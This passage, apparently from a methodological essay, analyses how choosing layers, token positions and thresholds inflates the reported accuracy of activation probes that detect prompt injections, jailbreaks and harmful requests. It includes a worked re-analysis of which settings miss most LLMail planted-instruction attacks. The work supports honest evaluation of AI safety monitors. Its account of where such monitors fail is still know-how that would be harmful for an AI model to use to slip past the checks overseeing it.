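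The procedure works only if the choice is automatic. Fox and Monette note that an analyst who chooses by looking at graphs can't repeat the choice independently in each round, because they remember the earlier rounds. For a probe, this means writing code that ranks the candidates by simplicity and breaks ties. Running several nested analyses with different rules and reporting the best one adds another selection step, which the nesting doesn't account for.

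### Cheaper versions

Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, saved computation by replacing the inner folds with a single validation split. Their probes predicted whether a document answers a search query. They used five outer folds, keeping all the documents for each of the 54 queries in the same fold, and used the inner validation split to choose the layer and one of 13 penalty strengths.

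They also reported the kappa from picking the layer by its test score, but only as an upper limit. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Over 18 comparisons, choosing the layer without using test scores lowered kappa by 0.013 on average and by 0.037 at most. This difference includes both the inflation of the best test score and any loss from choosing a worse layer.

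*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) separates choosing from reporting without any extra training. Its probes test what a model represents about the letters in words. For each of three test folds, it picks one of 12 layers using the scores already calculated on the other two folds. Taking the best layer overall would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The separation isn't complete, because in ordinary cross-validation the probes scored on the other two folds were trained partly on the test fold, but the method is still far better than reporting the best layer's score.

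### Partial nesting and shuffled labels

Nested cross-validation prevents selection bias only from choices made in the inner folds. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied 100 requests that conflict mildly with a model's values, such as one for a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B avoided answering 42 of them, usually by asking for clarification. A probe used 8,192 activations recorded just before each reply to predict whether the model would avoid answering. For each of 20 layers, Jalal-Kamali chose the penalty on inner folds and scored the probe on five outer folds. The reported balanced accuracy of 0.87 is the highest of the 20 scores, so the choice of layer, unlike the choice of penalty, was not nested.

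With 100 requests, a score of 0.87 has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the 20 layers were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.75, picking the best layer would inflate the reported score by about 3 points. The real inflation is probably smaller, because early layers were clearly worse. All the layers from 36 onwards scored between 0.83 and 0.87, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the highest score. Each request appeared only once in this test, but the folds balanced the labels and did not group requests by topic.

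Jalal-Kamali also ran a label-shuffling test, which estimates how well the same procedure would score if there were nothing to find.

1. Shuffle the labels at random, keeping one label for each group of related prompts.
2. Rerun the whole procedure, including every choice, and record the score.
3. Repeat this B times and count the shuffles, b, that score at least as high as the real data.
4. Calculate the p-value, (b + 1) / (B + 1).

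From layer 16 onwards, none of the 200 shuffles matched the real score, so the p-value was 1/201, or 0.005. This p-value applies to a layer fixed in advance. A Bonferroni correction for 20 layers would raise it to 0.10, and lowering it to 0.05 would require at least 399 shuffles. It would be better to record the highest score across all layers in each shuffle and compare 0.87 with those maxima. The same 200 shuffles would then be enough, and a score this far above 0.5 would very probably pass.

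A shuffling test shows whether a search has found any signal. It doesn't correct the size of the score, and it can't distinguish a useful signal from a superficial one, because shuffling destroys both. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model that hadn't written any of the replies. This probe set a more demanding baseline than 0.5. It scored 0.72, apparently because some requests are more ambiguous than others.

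### Resampling the choice

Tsamardinos and colleagues' bootstrap repeats the choice without repeating the training. With groups and the one-standard-error rule added, it works like this:

1. Cross-validate every candidate once in grouped folds, and store its prediction for each prompt when that prompt was left out.
2. Draw groups at random with replacement, as many as the dataset contains.
3. Apply the whole selection rule to the drawn prompts, with a newly calculated band.
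4. Score the chosen candidate on the groups that weren't drawn, on average about 37 per cent of them.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the scores.

Jiao and Anderson's search would require nearly five million stored predictions and no further training. As with nested cross-validation, the result describes the procedure rather than one frozen probe. It tends to be slightly pessimistic because the rule makes somewhat worse choices on a draw than on the full data. A draw contains repeats, so it gives the rule about as much information as half as many distinct prompts would. Using the one-standard-error rule in step 3 is an untested extension.

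The method can't correct errors made before step 1 stored the predictions. If the team selected features on all the prompts, or if the folds leaked, every draw is affected. The method also needs enough groups. When Bonás and colleagues resampled 11 families of scenarios to measure the uncertainty of their probe scores, 35 per cent of the draws for one model contained no unsafe response, because both of that model's unsafe responses came from the same family.

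Kramár and colleagues instead resampled the starting points for training. For each architecture, they repeatedly drew from its 100 starting points, selected the one with the lowest validation loss, and recorded its test loss. Their selected probe beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6 per cent of draws, but beat AlphaEvolve's probe in only 51 per cent. Every draw used the same prompts, so these percentages account for random variation in training but not in the sample of prompts.

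### Bounds that hold for every candidate

A team that needs only a lower confidence bound on the classifier's performance can use the same data to choose the classifier and report the bound, provided that the bound holds for all the candidates at once. A joint bootstrap is less conservative than the Bonferroni correction.

1. Train all the candidates, and score them on the same separate evaluation data.
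2. Resample the groups in the evaluation data. For each candidate, calculate how many standard errors the new score lies above the original one.
3. Record the largest of these numbers, and repeat many times.
4. Find the value q that 95 per cent of the recorded numbers don't exceed.
5. Choose a candidate by any rule, and report its score minus q standard errors.

For ten probes whose scores have a correlation of 0.75, q is about 2.3, compared with 2.58 for Bonferroni and 1.64 for a single probe fixed in advance. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a winning score of 90.7 per cent has a lower bound of about 88.5 per cent. Testing one probe on 1,000 new prompts would give an average bound of 88.4 per cent, so here the joint bound is just as good and requires no new data. Rink and Brannath's method refines the same idea. It is only approximate for cross-validated scores, because each score comes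 from several trained versions of a candidate.

The bound also depends on an accurate standard error and on evaluation prompts that resemble those in deployment. It doesn't give an unbiased estimate of performance, so a team still needs separate data to compare its probe with a rival.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) illustrates the risk of leaving out the adjustment. It studies rules for stopping early to save computation in language models that run the same layers repeatedly. One of its selection rules considers only settings whose estimated performance loss and 95 per cent upper bound on that loss are both at most one percentage point, then picks the one that saves the most computation. The paper acknowledges that the chosen setting's bound is too optimistic, because the same data were used to choose the setting and to calculate its bound, with no correction for the number of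 settings. In one set of experiments, the loss exceeded one point in 3 of 15 held-out tests, but this is only suggestive because held-out losses are noisy too.

A safety team faces the same problem when it tries many thresholds and keeps the one that catches the most attacks with a measured false-positive rate below 1 per cent. A method called Learn then Test treats each threshold as a separate hypothesis test and limits the chance of accepting any threshold whose true false-positive rate is too high.

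### What to report

Readers can judge a published score only if they know how the team arrived at it. The last column of this table shows the items for Jiao and Anderson's search.

| Item | What to state | Jiao and Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Every combination tried, including thresholds, random starting points and abandoned versions | 648, from 36 layers, 3 pooling methods and 6 penalties, with one threshold |
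| Order of simplicity | The full order, the tie-breaks, and when the team fixed them | None needed, because they took the highest score |
| Groups | What the folds keep together, and the number of groups | Trajectories with the same scenario and user request |
| Selection rule | The score, the band, and how the team estimated the correlation | Highest macro-F1 over four folds |
| Source of the final score | Which data, how many times the team has scored them, and whether the result describes one frozen classifier or a procedure | 80.7 for one frozen probe, scored once on 1,900 trajectories |

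The selection score, 80.9 here, is worth printing next to the final score, clearly labeled. A large gap between them would suggest heavy selection, leakage between folds, or test data that differs in kind from the data used for selection.

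## A worked choice among seven probe settings

*When Benchmarks Lie* includes a table of safety probe accuracies for seven combinations of layer and token position in Llama-3.1-8B. It gives the accuracy of each combination on 17 datasets, always for a probe trained without that dataset. These results can be used to try both versions of the one-standard-error rule, though the paper applies neither. The averages over datasets, the bands and the selection exercise below are new calculations from the paper's rounded figures.

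### The seven settings

The probes are all linear, use a threshold of 0.5, and differ only in where they read the model's activations. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 31 is the last. The "last user token" is the marker that ends the user's message. The "final token" comes four tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that opens the model's reply.

| Setting | Average over datasets | Average over prompts | BIPIA | HarmBench | LLMail |
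|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 27, last user token | 81.4 | 82.3 | 59.9 | 44.8 | 84.0 |
| Layer 31, final token | 80.9 | 78.9 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 29.1 |
| Layer 31, last user token | 80.6 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 42.8 | 71.4 |
| Layer 27, final token | 79.0 | 76.5 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 24.1 |
| Layer 25, last user token | 77.0 | 74.2 | 14.2 | 44.5 | 72.1 |
| Layer 23, last user token | 76.5 | 71.9 | 7.9 | 43.0 | 56.4 |
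| Layer 19, last user token | 76.1 | 71.6 | 7.4 | 45.5 | 58.4 |

Each of the last three columns covers one dataset on which the settings differ widely. BIPIA contains emails, code and tables with malicious instructions hidden in them. HarmBench consists of harmful requests. LLMail contains emails with planted instructions, taken from the public challenge that *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes.

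The first column counts every dataset equally, because the aim is to predict how a probe will do on the next unfamiliar source. The second column, from the paper, counts every prompt equally, so BIPIA's 15,000 prompts weigh 37 times as much as HarmBench's 400. Fomin concludes from the prompt averages that the final token is consistently worse. When datasets count equally, the final token is slightly better at layer 31, where it does better on 11 datasets and worse on five, including by 42 points on LLMail.

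Probes at the two positions may be measuring different things. Mishra and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template track the model's decision to refuse. A model that refuses HarmBench requests but answers an email without detecting the planted instruction would produce this pattern. If so, the choice of token depends partly on which attacks the team most needs to catch, which a standard error cannot determine.

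### Calculating the bands

Layer 27 at the last user token has the highest average accuracy. Its 17 accuracies have a standard deviation of 15.9 points, so the standard error is 15.9/√17, or 3.85 points. The original rule uses this standard error as its band. The other two bands depend on how closely each setting's accuracies follow the top setting's from dataset to dataset.

| Setting | Points behind the best | Correlation with the best | Adjusted standard error | Standard error of the difference |
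|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, final token | 0.47 | 0.63 | 2.35 | 3.74 |
| Layer 31, last user token | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Layer 27, final token | 2.38 | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.33 |
| Layer 25, last user token | 4.34 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 2.74 |
| Layer 23, last user token | 4.85 | 0.84 | 1.54 | 3.37 |
| Layer 19, last user token | 5.28 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 3.43 |

All three bands exclude layers 19, 23 and 25. Layer 31 at the last user token, which is 0.81 points behind the best setting, counts as comparable to it under the original rule and the standard error of the difference, but not under the modified rule.

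The modified rule does accept layer 27 at the final token, even though it is 2.38 points behind the winner. This follows from the formula. Layer 31 at the last user token does well and badly on much the same datasets as the winner, so even a small deficit is evidence against it. The final-token probes do well on different datasets, so their averages are harder to compare with the winner's.

With only 17 datasets, the rejection of layer 31 is fragile. By the usual approximation, the correlation of 0.97 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.92 to 0.99. The adjusted band would be 1.1 points at the lower correlation and 0.4 at the higher, and the deficit of 0.81 lies between them. Yates and colleagues cite evidence that standard errors for log-likelihood scores are unreliable with fewer than 100 observations. They consider the problem mostly harmless because doubtful cases then go to the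 simpler model, but that argument applies only if we know which model is simpler.

### Whether an earlier layer is simpler

Every probe here has 4,096 weights, one per activation, so none is simpler in the statistical sense. A team could still put earlier layers first for speed, since a probe on layer 27 can produce a score after 28 of the model's 32 layers have run. Or it could treat the last layer as the default, as Fomin does, because it is the final stage of processing and a common choice in previous work.

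These are the choices under each order, with the earlier token breaking ties within a layer:

| Order | Original rule | Standard error of the difference | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest layer first | Layer 27, last user token | Layer 27, last user token | Layer 27, last user token |
| Layer 31 first | Layer 31, last user token | Layer 31, last user token | Layer 31, final token |

If earlier layers come first in the order, the band makes no difference, because the earliest acceptable setting is also the top scorer. If layer 31 comes first, its last user token misses the modified rule's band by 0.16 points, so the rule selects the final token, which catches 29 per cent of the LLMail attacks instead of 71. A team that had decided to read only the last user token would stay with layer 27 under the modified rule. The order and the tie-break therefore matter at least as much as the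 formula for the band.

### Choosing on 16 datasets and testing on the seventeenth

The same 17 datasets were used to pick the winner and to calculate its average of 81.4 per cent, so that average may be too high. To test the choice on a dataset not used to make it, we can leave out one dataset, pick the setting with the highest average on the other 16, and record that setting's accuracy on the one left out. Repeating this for each dataset gives 17 accuracies.

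Layer 27 at the last user token wins outright in 15 rounds. When Yanismiraoui, a set of multilingual jailbreaks, is left out, it ties with layer 31 at the final token. Both then average 82.6 per cent, with identical totals in the rounded table. Choosing layer 27 adds an accuracy of 61.4 per cent to the results, whereas layer 31 would add 53.4 per cent.

Leaving out LLMail clearly changes the choice. Layer 31 at the final token then averages 84.2 per cent on the remaining datasets, against 81.2 for the usual winner, layer 27 at the last user token. On LLMail itself, layer 31 gets only 29.1 per cent right, while layer 27 gets 84.0. This one round lowers the average over all 17 datasets from 81.4 to 78.2 per cent. Breaking the Yanismiraoui tie the other way would lower it further, to 77.7.

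The same exercise works for the one-standard-error rules, with the band recalculated in every round and the Yanismiraoui tie again going to layer 27:

| How the team chooses | Chosen setting's average on all 17 | Average on the left-out datasets | Costly change of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 81.4 | 78.2 | LLMail: layer 31, final token, scores 29.1 |
| Modified rule, earliest layer first | 81.4 | 78.2 | The same |
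| Original rule, earliest layer first | 81.4 | 78.3 | BIPIA: layer 19 scores 7.4 |
| Original rule, layer 31 first | 80.6 | 80.6 | None |

With earlier layers first, the original rule avoids the LLMail failure because its wide band still includes layer 27 at the last user token. But the wide band also causes a failure on BIPIA. With BIPIA held out, layer 19 is 2.3 points behind the best setting and the band is 3.8 points, so the rule selects layer 19, which then gets 7.4 per cent of BIPIA right. The modified rule's band for layer 19 in that round is 1.2 points, so it excludes that layer.

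If layer 31 comes first, the original rule picks that layer's last user token in every round. The score doesn't drop, because the data never influence the choice. Choosing this order for its result here would be another selection on the same 17 datasets, so the result doesn't show that it is the best of the four procedures.

The drop of 3.2 points is also a very rough estimate of how much selection lowers the score. It is the average of 16 rounds with no drop and one with a drop of 54.9 points, so its standard error is 3.2 points too. The drop shows that the winner's lead was not stable, and that the alternative could fail badly on the dataset that had kept it from winning.

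The problem remains when every prompt counts equally. LLMail is then the only dataset whose removal changes the choice, again to layer 31 at the final token, and the average falls from 82.3 to 77.1 per cent.

### Why this only approximates nested cross-validation

The accuracy of 29.1 per cent is a fair test of that probe, which never trained on LLMail. But LLMail could still affect the choice of setting, even with its column ignored, because the probes behind the other scores trained on it. The table's score for BIPIA, for example, comes from a probe trained on the other 16 datasets, including LLMail.

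Full nested cross-validation would train each inner probe without the dataset held out for that round or the dataset being scored. In the round that holds out LLMail, for example, the BIPIA score would come from a probe trained on the other 15 datasets. The same probe can supply the LLMail score in the round that holds out BIPIA, so each pair of datasets needs only one probe per setting. With 136 pairs and seven settings, this requires 952 additional probes. Fomin reports that a logistic regression takes minutes per round, which makes this practical once the activations are stored.

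The missing step could change which setting is chosen, because related datasets affect each other's scores. When Fomin left out all three collections of indirect prompt injections, accuracy on LLMail was 9.9 points higher than with only LLMail left out. Training on BIPIA and InjecAgent had apparently made the probe worse at recognising LLMail attacks. Removing LLMail from training might also raise or lower the inner scores for BIPIA and InjecAgent, by different amounts at different settings.

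If the bootstrap of Tsamardinos and colleagues drew whole datasets from this table, 36 per cent of the draws would not include LLMail. In those draws, layer 31 at the final token would usually beat layer 27 at the last user token. An average over many draws would at least depend less on a single round.

### The settings that the paper reports

For Llama-3.1-8B, *When Benchmarks Lie* reports layer 31 at the last user token, which it calls a "principled default", though it acknowledges that layer 27 does slightly better. If Fomin chose the default before seeing the table, selection did not inflate its prompt-averaged accuracy of 81.8 per cent. Choosing the best setting would have raised that figure by only half a percentage point.

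For its other models, the paper reports the setting with the highest leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which used layer 42 for Gemma-3-27B and layers 27 and 23 for the two Qwen models. This choice biases those models' scores upward. The bias can't explain why Llama did better than both Qwen models, since it favours Qwen, but it could account for some of Gemma's lead over Llama, which is only 0.008 in AUROC.

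Testing on unfamiliar data doesn't prevent selection optimism if the same data is used to pick the layer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) holds out new attacks, tasks and agent instructions, then reports each model at the layer with the highest AUROC on that split. The paper calls this result a descriptive maximum. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect of this practice in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 comparisons. In nine of the comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's output only because the layer was chosen on the test data.

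### What 17 datasets can establish

The table can't show whether a probe at the last user token works better on layer 27 or layer 31. Layer 27 wins on nine datasets, loses on six and ties on two. Its average lead is 0.81 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.8. Without LLMail, the lead falls to 0.07 points. If the differences were equally variable across more datasets, it would take about 94 datasets for a lead of 0.81 points to reach two standard errors.

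The 17 datasets aren't independent draws from all possible sources, either. Three contain indirect injections, two contain plain harmful requests, and some of the benign collections share prompts. One way to account for this is to average within each of the paper's six categories first, then across categories, which changes the winner. Layer 31 at the final token comes first with 78.8 per cent, and layer 27 at the last user token is third with 77.8. This average isn't obviously better, because it gives the single password-extraction dataset as much weight as all five benign ones together.

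Weighting matters even more in the paper's partial results for Llama-3.3-70B. Layer 50 scores 83.0 per cent and the final layer, 79, scores 82.5 per cent when every prompt counts equally, but layer 79 is ahead by 81.8 to 77.4 per cent when every dataset counts equally.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) extend the benchmark to 29 datasets of 25 to 15,000 prompts each. They object to weighting the datasets equally because noise in the smallest ones can dominate the average. This is less of a concern for the 17 datasets here, which each have at least 400 prompts. If prompts within a dataset are independent, their sampling error adds only about 0.2 points to the uncertainty of the winner's average, compared with a standard error of 3.85 points between datasets.

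David and colleagues also found that accuracy depended more on which dataset they held out than on which of five probe designs they used. All five scored below 3 per cent on APIGen-MT, a collection of harmless conversations with tool-using agents. Adding an 18th dataset with a score that low would cut the winner's average by over four points, more than the full width of the original rule's band.

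Some of the differences may come from the threshold. About 95 per cent of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, so the layer 19 probe, with an accuracy of 7.4 per cent, flagged almost none of them at a threshold of 0.5. For the layer 31 probe, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on another dataset. A search over thresholds as well as layers might rank the settings differently.

The best place to read the activations may be outside the seven settings. David and colleagues kept layer 31 but added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activations at the end of that text. This raised the linear probe's accuracy on left-out datasets from 77.5 to 81.5 per cent, averaged over prompts.

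A team could also combine several layers instead of choosing one. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) leaves out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn. In that test, a simple method that combines class averages from many layers reached an AUROC of 0.889, against 0.842 for the best single-layer probe. It did better in 46 of 63 combinations of model and benchmark, although it had done worse on familiar data. In Fomin's table, layer 27 at the last user token and layer 31 at the final token have similar averages and a correlation of only 0.63, so they are good candidates for averaging predictions, as Yates and colleagues suggest. The published accuracies aren't enough to tell whether the combination would catch more attacks, because that depends on the two probes' scores for each prompt.
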